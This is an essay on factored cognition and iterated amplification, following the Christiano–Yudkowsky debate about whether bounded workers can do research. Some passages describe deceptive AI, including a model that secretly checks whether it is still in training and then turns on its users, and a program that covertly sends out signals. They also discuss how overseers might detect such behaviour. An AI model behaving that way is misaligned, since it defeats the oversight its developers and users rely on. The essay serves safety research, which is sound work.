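# Whether research-grade work needs an understanding of the whole that no bounded worker holds

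## The question, and three things it can mean

Factored cognition means solving a hard thinking task by dividing it into small, self-contained sub-tasks and giving each to a worker who knows little or nothing about the rest. Several proposals for building safe AI depend on it. They replace one powerful system that works on a problem for weeks with many short, narrow pieces of work, any of which a person could check. A long-standing objection is that the best intellectual work cannot be divided this way. On this view, choosing a research direction, designing a complicated system or writing a long book requires a mind that understands the whole problem, and no set of instructions can convey that understanding. Defenders of factored cognition reply that a group can have such an understanding even when none of its members does.

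*Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a non-profit that studied the matter with human volunteers, starts with the questions a person can answer in fifteen minutes at a computer. There are many of these, but they don't include detailed questions about supersymmetry if the person has never heard of it. In the thought experiment, this person gets 100 assistants, copies with the same ability and the same fifteen minutes, whose answers arrive instantly. Each assistant also gets 100 assistants. The tree then has 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of thinking, but no one in it thinks for more than fifteen minutes. Ought wanted to know which questions, if any, would remain unanswerable as the tree grew.

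*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives a more everyday example. Someone must decide which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better. That person asks which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Whoever gets the cost question splits it into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city and so on. Further down, a worker gets only a description of one project and a request to find comparable projects and estimate what they cost. The worker can do this without learning that there is a rival design or a choice to make. The answers then go back up the tree, and someone combines them at each level.

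Everyone in that tree is a bounded worker, a person or AI instance that sees only part of a task and has limited time or reading capacity for it. A worker's brief is everything they receive about the task, the instruction plus any notes or other material. The natural alternative is a full-context reasoner, a single person or model that keeps the whole task and its history available while working.

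Paul Christiano called an idealised version of the tree HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers each sub-question exactly as that person would with the same machine. The tree therefore has no bottom. Nobody can run HCH, but it defines what a practical system should try to approximate.

Amplification and distillation is the practical system. Christiano and colleagues begin with a model $X$ that answers at random. A human $H$ takes a question, asks several copies of $X$ sub-questions, and combines their answers into one. They write this assembly as $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. Early on, the copies are useless and $H$ does all the work. Amplification makes a stronger system out of many calls to a weaker one. Distillation then trains $X$ to produce in one step the answer that the assembly reached slowly, and $H$ uses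 the improved $X$ in the next round. Distillation limits the computation needed, because without it the tree of calls would gain a level every round and grow exponentially.

The 2018 paper got this to work on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with a hand-coded program doing the splitting in place of a human. The paper says these experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems. It assumes they can, and cites the success of human organisations as support.

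### Why isolate the steps

Dividing labour helps people get more done, but isolating the workers is also meant to make their reasoning easier to inspect, as Ought explained in a 2018 talk. The ordinary way to train a capable system is to reward good results without judging the reasoning, which hides what the system is trying to do. If each sub-question instead goes to a different person for fifteen minutes, and these people share only recorded questions and answers, then in Ought's phrase there is "no unobserved latent state" that builds up over time. A bad result could only come from a series of steps that people had endorsed, and a reviewer could read those steps. Ought calls this a better starting point but "far from a guarantee".

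Isolation also makes it hard for a worker to carry out a long plan. An agent that means to mislead its overseers over several weeks has to remember what it has told them, know which parts of the project matter, and see where its own actions lead. A worker that exists only to answer one sub-question can do very little of this. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) makes the same case for language models, arguing that when every step has a narrow purpose, developers can strictly limit what the model sees and affects, audit it more easily, and leave separate agents less room to collude. The paper leaves open the central question of which kinds of task are hard to divide this finely.

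The argument has a weakness even where dividing the task works, because distillation discards the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to solve problems in its own way, perhaps with heuristics that treat each problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage, since solving the pieces separately "can be much less efficient". But an inspector can then read only the tree that supplied the training examples, and has no such record of how the finished model solves problems. Ought's answer was to add other tools for looking inside the model. A few years later, its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* also warned of strong pressure to tune all the components of a system together for the best overall score, after which none of them has a clear meaning on its own.

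### Four ways to bound a worker

"Bounded" covers at least four different limits, and an experiment that imposes one of them may say little about the others.

The most obvious limit on a worker is time. Ought gives a worker fifteen minutes in its thought experiments. In trials in late 2018, it generally gave people 90 seconds per sub-question, and came to suspect that the resulting panic made the problems harder than necessary.

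For a language model, the amount of text matters more than time. A model works from a context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, and it tends to reason worse as the window fills. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) argues that what matters is the peak length any single window has to handle, not the total across the task. Ten windows of moderate length may work better than one very long window, even if they contain more text in total.

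A worker can also lack a view of the other parts. In current AI products, a main agent often starts subagents, which are fresh instances of a model, each with one job. According to the same paper, a subagent cannot see the main agent's context and the main agent sees only the subagent's final output, so the main agent has to repeat the same information in one brief after another. A worker can also have little time but still see what others have done. In one of Ought's set-ups, each volunteer had ten minutes on a programming puzzle but could read everything that earlier volunteers had left behind. Those volunteers had a catch-up cost, which is the time or text a new worker spends learning what earlier workers did before adding anything. Someone who breaks down a question alone, writing and answering all the sub-questions, remembers the whole however short each step is, which is why Ought planned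 separate trials with "true isolation".

A worker can also be bounded by the size of its messages. After the 90-second trials, Ought leaned towards limiting each sub-question to 400 characters in and 400 out. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes a much tighter limit that Christiano had considered, which restricts a worker's inputs to a finite set. Christiano guessed that $10^8$ possible inputs would probably be safe and $10^{30}$ probably unsafe. In English prose, those sizes correspond to roughly 10 and 38 words. The tight limit is meant for security, since a long enough message might contain a misleading argument or a threat that turns a worker against its task, and the corrupted worker could then pass the message on.

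Saunders argues that if a worker can receive only a finite number of inputs, one could record the worker's response to each and replace the worker with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should therefore also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could do it. People also have knowledge that they can use only when they see a whole task. For example, a translator who sees three words at a time translates badly. Saunders thinks some of this knowledge cannot be broken into pieces at all.

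Pointers make the bandwidth limit less restrictive than it sounds. A pointer is a reference to material that a worker can pass along without opening. In an example from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker who has to summarise a book receives a pointer to it and opens just the first few sentences, leaving the rest for other workers. The tree can therefore handle a book that no single worker has read in full.

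None of the four is a limit on knowledge. A person with fifteen minutes still has years of schooling, and a language model with a one-paragraph brief has a good deal more, because training has put a broad general education into its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). Ought's imagined worker can't answer the supersymmetry question, but a current model can attempt it from memory. The brief has to supply the details of the project, such as what was tried last week, why it failed, and which constraints are firm. Some of that fits on a page. Accumulated knowledge about a problem is wide state when it is needed all at once and is hard to compress into a short note. Much of the dispute is about how common wide state is.

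Ought's example of a hard case is an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader has built up concepts and habits by doing the earlier exercises, but a fresh worker has not. A model's weights hold much of that preparation if the subject is a standard one covered in training, but they cannot if the subject is being invented in the project itself. Relying on the weights also has a safety drawback, because a model can do a lot of thinking within a single step that no brief or message records.

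### The work in dispute

The objection concerns work that seems to need holistic understanding, unlike long multiplication, which everyone agrees bounded workers can do. Holistic understanding here means understanding how the parts of a problem relate well enough to see how a change in one affects the rest.

One example is research taste, the skill of judging, before the results are in, which questions, experiments or approaches are worth pursuing. If a laboratory has twelve proposals and money for one, a worker who receives only proposal seven can check its statistics. But whether the laboratory should run it depends on the other eleven, on what a failed attempt two years ago really showed, and on what anyone could do next with either result.

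Deep design raises a similar problem. The transit example is easier for factored cognition than it first appears, because the tree that Christiano and colleagues draw compares two finished designs. They list producing a design separately, among the tasks beyond human scale. During design, moving a depot changes the running times, and therefore the number of trains and a maintenance estimate that a worker has already submitted.

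For long-form writing, *Iterated Distillation-Amplification, Gato, and Proto-AGI [Re-Explained]* gives the example of an epic fantasy novel in which people gain magical powers by swallowing metals. Different writers could draft different chapters, but if the writer of chapter three gives tin a new property, the heroes trapped in chapter thirty may have an easy way out that the writer of chapter thirty never thought of.

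### Three readings of the objection

"Bounded workers can't do this" might mean any of three claims. Each needs different evidence, and a person can accept one while rejecting the other two.

On the impossibility reading, no arrangement of bounded workers can do the work, however many there are and however long they take. This has to be a claim about discovering the right procedure, not executing it. Ought points out that a tree of questions and answers is computationally universal, meaning that it can carry out any algorithm given enough workers. If the tree can't design a transit system, it must be because workers doing short tasks can never find a procedure that would. A single clear success would refute this reading for that kind of work.

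On the efficiency reading, bounded workers can do the work but use too many resources to compete with a full-context reasoner. The bar is low for amplification because, as Christiano and colleagues note, ten agents who together do 10% better than one still give a useful training signal, and distillation removes the need to run all ten afterwards. Running the divided system directly is harder to justify. In Ought's trials, groups took at least one to two hours on reading questions that take one person five to ten minutes.

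People who build AI agents face this question now. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that subagents tend to help when few parts of a task depend on one another, and that a single agent often does better when the parts depend heavily on one another. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a formula for the trade-off. Let $h$ be the loss from one handoff, and let $A_\infty$ be the total loss from an overfull context that handing off would avoid. If $A_\infty \leq h$, the single agent is always at least as good. If $A_\infty > h$, then for some chunk size, dividing the work does better once the task is long enough. A model that used its whole context perfectly would have no such loss, so dividing the work would never do better. On this account, the cost reading depends partly on how well models handle long inputs, so whether it is true may change from one generation of models to the next.

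On the lost-purpose reading, bounded workers can do the work, perhaps even efficiently, but only as "human transistors", meaning workers, human or AI, who carry out steps of a larger computation without understanding what it does. Universality helps answer the impossibility reading, but it causes the problem here. Ought describes workers who apply some function to each item on a list "without the user knowing or caring about" what the function or the list contains. An inspector could approve every such step and still not know whether the tree's output was a plan for a bus network or for a fraud. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for this reading against Christiano.

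Successful research would not answer this objection. The safety case needed each step to mean something on its own, both to the worker who takes it and to the person who checks it. Suppose a thousand agents with short briefs produce a sound new theorem. That would be strong evidence against the impossibility reading for proofs of that sort, and if we knew what the work cost, it would bear on the cost reading too. To learn whether inspecting the steps was useful, someone would still have to go through the briefs one at a time and ask whether a step that served some other end would have looked any different.

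## The arguments from thought experiments, and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued against Christiano's plan in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). Christiano replied between the paragraphs of the text, and readers continued the argument in the comments. There was hardly any experimental evidence at the time, so both sides reasoned about imaginary workers. Much of the disagreement was about how long those workers live and what they know when they start.

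### Inventing an algorithm in one-day lives

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that would defeat a tree of bounded workers. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training moves a network's weights a little way down the slope of its error. Hessian-free optimization also uses the curvature of the error to choose better steps, without writing out the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

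The workers in the challenge are copies of one intelligent agent who starts out knowing only arithmetic. Each copy runs for at most a day, long enough to learn algebra. Yudkowsky wanted an idea with no everyday metaphor. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any such picture could explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone to design with it. Even if a good metaphor existed, he thought someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

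The argument is that nobody can invent the method without understanding calculus, and no worker lives long enough to understand calculus. So either the tree fails to invent the method, or it succeeds and the understanding is in the pattern of messages and in none of the workers, who are running a program they can't follow. Yudkowsky compares each worker to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, a very simple computer that can run any program.

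Yudkowsky uses John Searle's Chinese room to explain why the second outcome is unsafe. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, producing replies that read like a fluent speaker's. Searle used the story to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but the person inside couldn't use the room to order the dish they like. Likewise, workers can act on their good intentions only where they understand the work. People who don't know what Hessian-free optimization is can't tell whether the tree is using it for good or evil. Letting them break the rules when they see fit wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do it.

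Christiano said that harm comes from particular pressures within a system, such as a powerful search for the wrong thing. He did not defend the principle that a system of well-meaning parts must be safe. He hoped to build weak agents with no such search, and then to combine them without adding one. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still together carry out a harmful search, in which case "we're back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can divide cognitive work without resorting to such a search.

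He answered the point about calculus later, in the comments. He argued that people can distribute anything they can formalise, because different workers can look after different formal statements, and that intuition mainly lets a mathematician reach a conclusion faster than the formal steps would. If so, amplification should handle calculus well, because the tree does the slow formal work and training then produces a model that gets to the answer quickly.

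Hessian-free optimization itself shows how this could go. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $g(\theta)$ the slope of the error at that point, and $H$ the Hessian. If the error is close to a quadratic, the best step $d$ solves $Hd = -g(\theta)$. A standard method called conjugate gradients can solve that equation using only products $Hv$, where $v$ is a vector that changes from one round to the next. And for a small number $\epsilon$,

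$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta+\epsilon v)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon},$$

so two measurements of the slope give each product, and nobody has to write out $H$. One worker could look after the fact about conjugate gradients and another the fact about slopes. A third worker, with only a summary of each, could see that the second fact supplies what the first one needs.

A group could plausibly hold the finished method this way, but it's much less clear that a group could invent it this way, because in the example someone has already turned the ideas into statements that fit together. Yudkowsky's workers have no notion of a derivative and would have to come up with one before anybody could see what it was good for. Christiano's reply deals with knowledge that people have already formalised, and he says little about how they would formalise it. He also noted that workers who only manipulate formal statements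 may be unable to tell whether the theory they are building just makes predictions or is a program that pursues some goal.

The challenge is dated in one respect, because current language models have already learned calculus and Hessian-free optimization from their training data. A tree of such models would pass by recall. The same test would now require a concept that is absent from the training data and about as far from what the model has learned as calculus is from arithmetic. Such a concept is stranger and rarer than a new algorithm built from known mathematics.

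Yudkowsky's second argument was about where amplification would stop. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, the Go program, as a model for his plan. AlphaGo searches ahead to improve on its network's first guess at a move, and its developers then train the network to guess the improved move directly. Yudkowsky replied that the rules of Go provide an outside check on who won. He imagined a different network that has no outside score to learn from and plays slightly better the longer it runs, up to some level. A copy trained to play faster would never get past that level. By the same reasoning, he argued, amplification can't get further than the people in the tree would get with unlimited time.

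Christiano agreed, but didn't think it was a strong objection, because he expects even people who each have only a short time to converge on good enough answers eventually. That expectation is much the same as the claim in dispute. Yudkowsky's opposite view is also an intuition. He wasn't sure that a system of one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent fire or the wheel, but he believed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do "nice things". So he didn't object to dividing labour among people who live long enough. He understood the one-day limit to come from the training method, which needs many examples of people at work and couldn't get enough if each took a month.

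### A week each, or ten minutes each

In the comment thread, a commenter tried the argument on a problem that might take a scientist of John von Neumann's calibre a year: working out how to copy a human mind onto a computer and run it at 10,000 times normal speed. The commenter reasoned that however people divide this problem, solving it takes at least a year's worth of general reasoning, which has to accumulate new knowledge and build on it. In a tree of short-lived workers, that reasoning would happen on a kind of virtual machine made of "human transistors". Nobody knows how to make sure such a machine thinks safely, so the workers would either refuse to run it or run it and take the risk.

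Christiano pointed out that the tree has to divide the problem, not one person's year of thinking about it. He asked whether the commenter really believed that 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, couldn't match one scientist with a year. The problem of copying a mind seemed to him to divide in fairly ordinary ways. There are several possible approaches, which different people can look into. People can check an approach's steps and constraints separately, and others can test rival hypotheses about a process in the brain against one observation at a time. He could imagine doubting this for problems that need unusual creativity or complex concepts that a person has to handle intuitively, or if each worker received fewer than 100 bits of input.

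The commenter conceded that large teams of one-week scientists could plausibly reproduce any human intellectual progress, and do it safely, but was more sceptical of a trillion scientists with ten minutes each. The commenter thought that ten million of them couldn't match a single one-week scientist without acting like transistors. Ten million people with ten minutes each have about 190 years in total, nearly ten thousand times as long as the scientist with a week, so the disagreement has very little to do with total effort.

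The time needed to catch up limits how much new work the group can do. Suppose a worker lives for a time $T$ and needs a time $c$ to learn what the others have found. Then $N$ workers contribute at most $N(T-c)$ of new thinking, and nothing if $c \geq T$, however large $N$ is. The commenter guessed that a scientist might need a day or two to absorb the results so far, which would leave most of a week for new work, but a worker with only ten minutes would run out of time before catching up. The commenter was drawing a comparison with an old post on the blog *Slate Star Codex* about alchemists, whose thinking could go only as far as a lifetime allowed, and who partly got round this by condensing what they knew for the next generation.

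Christiano rejected the assumption that every worker has to learn everything, arguing that a group can split up its knowledge as well as its labour. His example was a theory on which reality is the only thing that satisfies two constraints, A and B. One person can be responsible for A and another for B, and neither needs to know the whole theory. He asked the commenter what people can do with knowledge in one head that a group can't do with the same knowledge spread across its members.

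Whether the person responsible for A is a human transistor depends on what A is. Someone responsible for a law of mechanics can ask whether it is true, think of cases where it might fail, and notice when somebody misuses it, whereas someone responsible for one row of an arbitrary code can only copy it out correctly. Christiano's example is too abstract to show which kind of thing A is. His reply succeeds for a given theory if people can divide it into parts that are meaningful on their own, which seems far more likely for a theory of bridges than for the judgement that a whole line of research is no longer productive.

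The ten-minute figure is also a figure about people, and the commenter expected that it might need revising. At normal reading speed, ten minutes is enough for about 2,500 words. Some current models can take in a brief as long as a book before they start work, so a model that runs for ten minutes may have a catch-up cost more like that of the one-week scientist. (It will also tend to reason worse with a book in its context.)

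Another commenter pointed out that ordinary companies achieve things no employee could, yet don't behave as wildly as Yudkowsky's bureaucracy might. Executives have a rough idea of the whole and rely on managers to make sure that nothing terrible is going on in the departments. The commenter concluded that in some arrangements of small agents, no agent can see the overall purpose, but this need not happen in a hierarchy whose top levels can see the plan. This is a good argument against the claim that workers always lose sight of the purpose when work is divided. It supports the strict version of factored cognition less well, because executives stay for years and remember earlier work, while HCH gives the person at the top no more time than anyone else.

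### The scientist who spends every week catching up

The term "wide state" comes from the same thread, where a commenter applied it first to numerical search. A program that looks for the best solution to a problem keeps track of where it is, where it has been, and which directions seemed promising. Sometimes this information fits in a small space. The simplex algorithm, which finds the best mix of quantities under linear constraints, keeps everything it needs in one table. One agent can carry out a step on the table and pass it to another who knows nothing about the earlier steps.

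The commenter doubted that creative science and engineering are like this. A scientist might arrive, spend a week digesting everything that has happened so far, and vanish before adding anything. The next scientist would do the same. For this to go on forever, several things have to be true at once. The next useful step has to depend on what came before, and it has to be impossible to say in advance which part of it matters, since otherwise a short selection would do. Nobody can have found a way to shorten the record without losing something essential. And reading the record has to take at least as long as a worker has. If all of that holds, adding workers achieves nothing. (The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes reach a similar conclusion from how engineers and scientists actually work.)

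The commenter's other example was a game-playing program organized as a tree of workers. Each worker studies one position in a game of Go, passes the positions that could follow from it to workers below, and reports a verdict to the worker above. This works well if the branches are independent. But a worker on one branch may discover that a group of stones is weaker than it looks, which would change what is worth studying on many other branches. AlphaGo avoids this problem because its developers train its intuition only between games, so every worker could have the same fixed copy. A better program might refine its intuition while considering the current game, and the commenter didn't see how to do that without passing messages between the branches.

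Christiano replied that a worker who needs a result from another branch can ask for that whole branch as a sub-question, and the tree will recompute it. This would be absurdly wasteful if anyone had to run the whole tree, but training uses only a few of its workers at any moment, with a trained model in place of the rest. As for the scientist's week, he hoped to spread the state over many workers, and agreed that it was an open question whether this would work. He then asked whether modern science had developed any understanding that couldn't be spread across many short-lived people in a way that let them answer the questions a long-lived person could answer with it, but the exchange ended without an example.

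Recomputing a branch helps a worker who knows which branch to ask about. The Go worker who has never heard of the weak stones has no reason to ask. One remedy is to check every pair of parts for effects. A project with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and a large tree could send a worker to each. But finding an effect that appears only when three parts change together means checking about 166 million triples, and larger groups soon become too numerous to check. Christiano's reply is therefore fairly strong when parts affect each other in pairs, and weak when an effect depends on many parts at once and nobody knows where to look. Formal limits on how much workers can communicate make the second case harder still.

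It's also difficult to give an example of knowledge that can't be compressed, because describing one clearly partly compresses it. The silence that followed Christiano's question is therefore only weak evidence for his side. But his opponents can't rely on the feeling that their own knowledge is wide, either, because people are often wrong about how much of what they know would fit into a good set of notes, and find out when somebody else has to take over the project.

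The wide-state commenter also worried about safety. If the workers are like function calls in a program, their good intentions hardly matter so long as they do their jobs, and safety depends on the overall procedure. Making that procedure safe might be as hard as making any other powerful AI system safe. Another reader thought Christiano's plan was already based on this view. According to that reader, well-meaning workers only guarantee that nobody is trying to sabotage the system, and the rest of the safety comes from thinking carefully in advance about how the workers should act. That answer would be acceptable for a procedure someone can write down beforehand, but it's awkward for research, where much of the procedure has to be discovered along the way.

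### Insight and trained skill

Some people doubt factored cognition because of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician whose results seemed to his colleagues to come from nowhere. They argue that other mathematicians can check his theorems step by step, and have checked most of them, but that there is no particular reason to think a step-by-step procedure would have produced them, and that no mathematician since seems to have reasoned in quite his way. Christiano wants HCH to be able to understand whatever the machine it oversees understands. If someone built a theorem-proving machine that reasoned as Ramanujan did, a tree of people who write out their reasoning might never manage that.

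The legend is probably exaggerated. In the best-known story, a friend read Ramanujan a magazine puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to $n$. The numbers on one side of a certain house, number $x$, add up to the same total as the numbers on the other side. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (a fraction nested inside another, without end) that contained every solution. Written out, the puzzle requires

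$$x^2=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad (2n+1)^2-2(2x)^2=1.$$

The second form is a case of Pell's equation, and textbooks solve it with the continued fraction for $\sqrt{2}$. One solution is house 204 on a street of 288. An experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute or so, and Ramanujan had worked on continued fractions for years. In another story, he remarks from a hospital bed that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways, but he had written that down in a notebook long before. The mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

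If Ramanujan recognised Pell's equation at once because of thousands of hours of practice, his insight is no longer mysterious. The argument may still hold, though, because a bounded worker without that practice won't recognise the equation. The example now concerns a trained skill rather than a flash of insight, and Christiano treats the two separately.

He proposes that the tree search for insights instead of waiting for one person to have the right idea. It can generate a very large number of candidates, perhaps by sampling the kinds of suggestion that people make, and evaluate each one. The commenter who raised wide state asked how workers would cover all the possibilities when some choices are continuous, and Christiano answered that they could pick at random. The number of candidates needed depends on how good the suggestions are. If an idea amounts to thirty independent yes-or-no choices,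 a blind search has about a billion candidates to get through, and if it amounts to sixty, about a billion billion. A search that large may also turn up a bad candidate that happens to fool whoever evaluates it. Christiano accepted this. He thought that the evaluation could be a much larger effort than the search, and that the important question was whether bounded workers could evaluate securely.

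He had a similar answer for theories that predict well but that nobody can break into parts. Such a theory might contain a program that works against its users. That program would have to compute how to subvert the system, and he argued that bounded workers could detect this if they could divide up the work of understanding those computations. He expected this work to be easier than the original job, so the checking would not be circular.

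Wei Dai's argument about trained skill would explain why the translator who sees three words at a time does badly. The argument is that a practised skill is in the connections of a brain, and a person can use it only by running that brain on the sort of input they practised on. Christiano called this a "tight impossibility argument" against getting at such knowledge through very short messages. In science, he said, using someone's training might require that person to hold an entire hypothesis in their head. He evidently welcomed such objections. In *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of his approach, he awarded Wei Dai $5,000 for a discussion of how hard it is to learn corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, in small pieces.

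Christiano replies that the tree can give up the skill and learn the task again from data. Consider a radiologist who glances at a scan and sees that something is wrong. Workers who each see one square centimetre of the scan can't borrow that ability, but they could study thousands of old scans and their diagnoses, look for patterns, and build their own procedure. For Christiano, the important question is whether people who had never trained for a task could, working as a tree, find a good way to learn it from the data. He never expected the tree to know facts about the world without data.

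That is quite a good answer for radiology, because hospitals have a great many scans, but a much worse one for research taste. A laboratory that wants to know which of twelve proposals to fund has only a few dozen past projects to learn from. Many of them date from a time when the field had different problems, and some took ten years to produce results. An experienced scientist has also learned many small lessons that nobody recorded. The tree can relearn a skill only if the evidence the expert learned it from still exists in a form that workers can read.

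Relearning could also take a lot of computation. Christiano has sometimes assumed that a tree limited to $kN$ steps, for some modest $k$, can understand anything that a tree limited to $N$ steps can do. Critics see no reason to expect so small an increase, because understanding a convoluted algorithm may require theory that nobody has yet. If $N$ is a million and $k$ is 10, understanding takes ten million steps, but if the number of steps grows with the square of $N$, it takes a trillion. The tree could flag as suspicious anything that it can't understand within its limit. This would be safe, but it would also reject every Ramanujan whose methods were too hard to follow.

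### Where the understanding goes after training

Several of these replies rely on distillation. They allow the tree to recompute whole branches, search blindly and relearn what experts already know, because nobody will ever run it in full. In a tree where everyone has 100 assistants, the fifth level below the top has ten billion workers. With distillation, each training example needs one human and about 100 calls to the current model. Five rounds of distillation replace five levels of the tree, provided that every round of imitation is nearly perfect. Christiano says that the tree's inefficiency affects how many rounds are needed but has little direct effect on the cost of training.

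So the reply does answer the efficiency reading. Christiano needs that answer because, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he puts more weight than MIRI does on making safe systems that can compete with unsafe ones. He told Yudkowsky that a system even ten times slower than its rivals would almost certainly be doomed. But distillation can only copy an ability that the amplified system has, so if no arrangement of workers finds the right research direction, the model has nothing to imitate.

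Suppose the tree does find it, and a model learns to imitate the tree. The model then looks a lot like Wei Dai's expert, because it has a trained skill stored in its weights and works on whole inputs. It may well have the holistic understanding that none of the workers had. If so, the objectors were wrong that bounded workers can't produce such an understanding, but partly right that a single mind ends up using it, in a way that no question or answer in the tree records.

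Yudkowsky gives the example of a system trained to write a program that solves a Rubik's cube. It's easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. He thought that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would escape this problem, since its outputs would have exactly the properties of that person's outputs. Christiano agreed, but considered perfect imitation implausible and had never planned to rely on it. If the imitation is imperfect, people's endorsement of every step in the tree no longer guarantees much about the model.

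Alex Zhu wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a sympathetic guide to Christiano's plan, and Christiano had no major disagreements with the guide. But in *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*, Zhu doubts that an overseer could rely on the reasons a trained model gives for its behaviour. He imagines a model that spends 99% of its thinking on being helpful and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether it is still in training. When it concludes that training is over, it turns on its users.

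Christiano answers that the overseer can do more than read explanations. It can look at what the model does, test it in hypothetical situations, and may be able to share some of the model's internal workings. People searching for dangerous inputs can also have advantages that don't exist in real use. For example, they might set the model's internal activity directly, or look for any input that triggers even slightly suspicious reasoning. Christiano also told Zhu that if the tools for looking inside a model can't detect reasoning about whether it is in training, relying on them won't work. How good the tools have to be depends on how likely a model is to go wrong in the first place.

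After distillation, safety depends on instruments for reading weights and on tests of behaviour, which a developer would also need for a model trained in the ordinary way. The safety argument that made bounded workers attractive needed no special instruments. The tree still helps, since it can supply better training examples and a more capable overseer. But the better the model gets at seeing a problem whole, the less an overseer can learn from the briefs about how it does so. And if an overseer did understand everything in the model, there might be no reason to train it by millions of small adjustments, because developers could write the program directly.

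### The forecast of demonstrations

Neither side thought more argument would settle whether research can be divided. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for his *Alignment Newsletter*, had a "weak intuition" that many important tasks can't easily be broken up, and was optimistic that experiments would show whether this was right. In the comments, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces fairly, without acting as human transistors. He was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations within about one to two years.

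For hard problems, he expected one of two substitutes for having a crowd carry out the whole task. Machine learning might do some of the work, although anything as complicated as Hessian-free optimization would have to wait for much stronger models. Or people could leave parts of the reasoning unfinished, with an ordinary person standing in for each missing part, and fill in the details only where a sceptic challenged them. If every question is split into 100 others, a reasoning tree three levels deep ends in a million small questions, but a sceptic who follows one doubtful line to the bottom needs to see only three of the splits.

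Two years later a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and the answer was "I think not." Christiano replied that there had been reasonable progress on easier questions, particularly some physics problems, though it was much slower than he had hoped. He said that enough progress on the easier questions would satisfy the spirit of his remark. He had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and how long things take to get done, and said that others should draw their own conclusions. He also said that Hessian-free optimization was not among the harder cases.

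A missed forecast is stronger evidence against Christiano's view the more likely success would have been if he was right. Someone who started at even odds on whether work of this kind can be divided, and who gave a demonstration within two years a 60% chance if it can and 5% if it can't, should be down to about 30% after two years without one. If they thought from the start that such an experiment would be very difficult to organise, and so gave it only a 20% chance even if the work can be divided, they should drop only to about 46%. Christiano's explanation of the delay is closer to the second case, but his original forecast was closer to the first. He suggested that the reader check again in another year and count it as further, independent evidence if things didn't look much better even on the easy problems.

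## What theory says about dividing a problem

Taken literally, the impossibility reading is false. Alan Turing gave the reason in a 1936 paper, parts of which Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint in their textbook *Computability*. To define what anyone could calculate by following rules, he began with a person doing sums on squared paper. This person can take in a limited number of symbols at a glance and has a finite number of states of mind. Turing broke the work into steps that are hard to imagine dividing further, such as changing one symbol or moving to a nearby square. He pointed out that the person could stop after any step and forget everything, as long as they left a note explaining how to continue. In the extreme case, they do one step per sitting, and each note contains just enough to take the next step and write the next note.

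A different stranger could resume the calculation each time, and their notes could stay short because the paper holds everything else. The paper might run for miles without any worker seeing more than a few squares of it. Emil Post, working independently in the same year, described an even more limited worker, who can only mark a box, erase the mark, move left or right, and tell whether a box is marked, while following a fixed list of directions.

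If a computer could simulate a scientist's thinking, a relay like this could carry it out too. Somebody would have to write the directions, or the workers could in principle find them by trying every possible list, running each for a little longer in turn, and checking any answers that came out. But there are about $10^{301}$ lists that are 1,000 bits long, and the method works only for problems where workers can recognise a right answer.

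The proof therefore does not bear on the efficiency reading. It does provide a clear example of the lost-purpose reading, because Turing's relay worker carries out each step without needing to know what the computation is for.

### Trees of workers with limited time

In complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they need, the standard model of a bounded worker is an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The problems that such algorithms can solve form the class P. The class PSPACE contains the problems that algorithms can solve with the same limit on memory but no limit on time.

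A tree of P workers can solve any problem in PSPACE. The usual way to see this is with a game in which two players take turns setting variables to true or false. The first player wants a given formula to come out true and the second wants it false. With three variables, the question whether the first player can force a win is

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\;\varphi(x_1,x_2,x_3),$$

which means that there is a choice of $x_1$ such that, for every $x_2$, some $x_3$ makes the formula $\varphi$ true. A worker receives the formula with some of the variables already set. They ask two sub-questions, one with the next variable true and one with it false. If it's the first player's turn, the answer is yes when either sub-answer is yes. If it's the second player's turn, both must be yes. Workers at the bottom have no variables left to set and just evaluate the formula. Each job is small and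 each brief is about as long as the original question. Since anyone can translate a PSPACE problem into a game of this sort without making it unmanageably long, the tree reaches the whole class.

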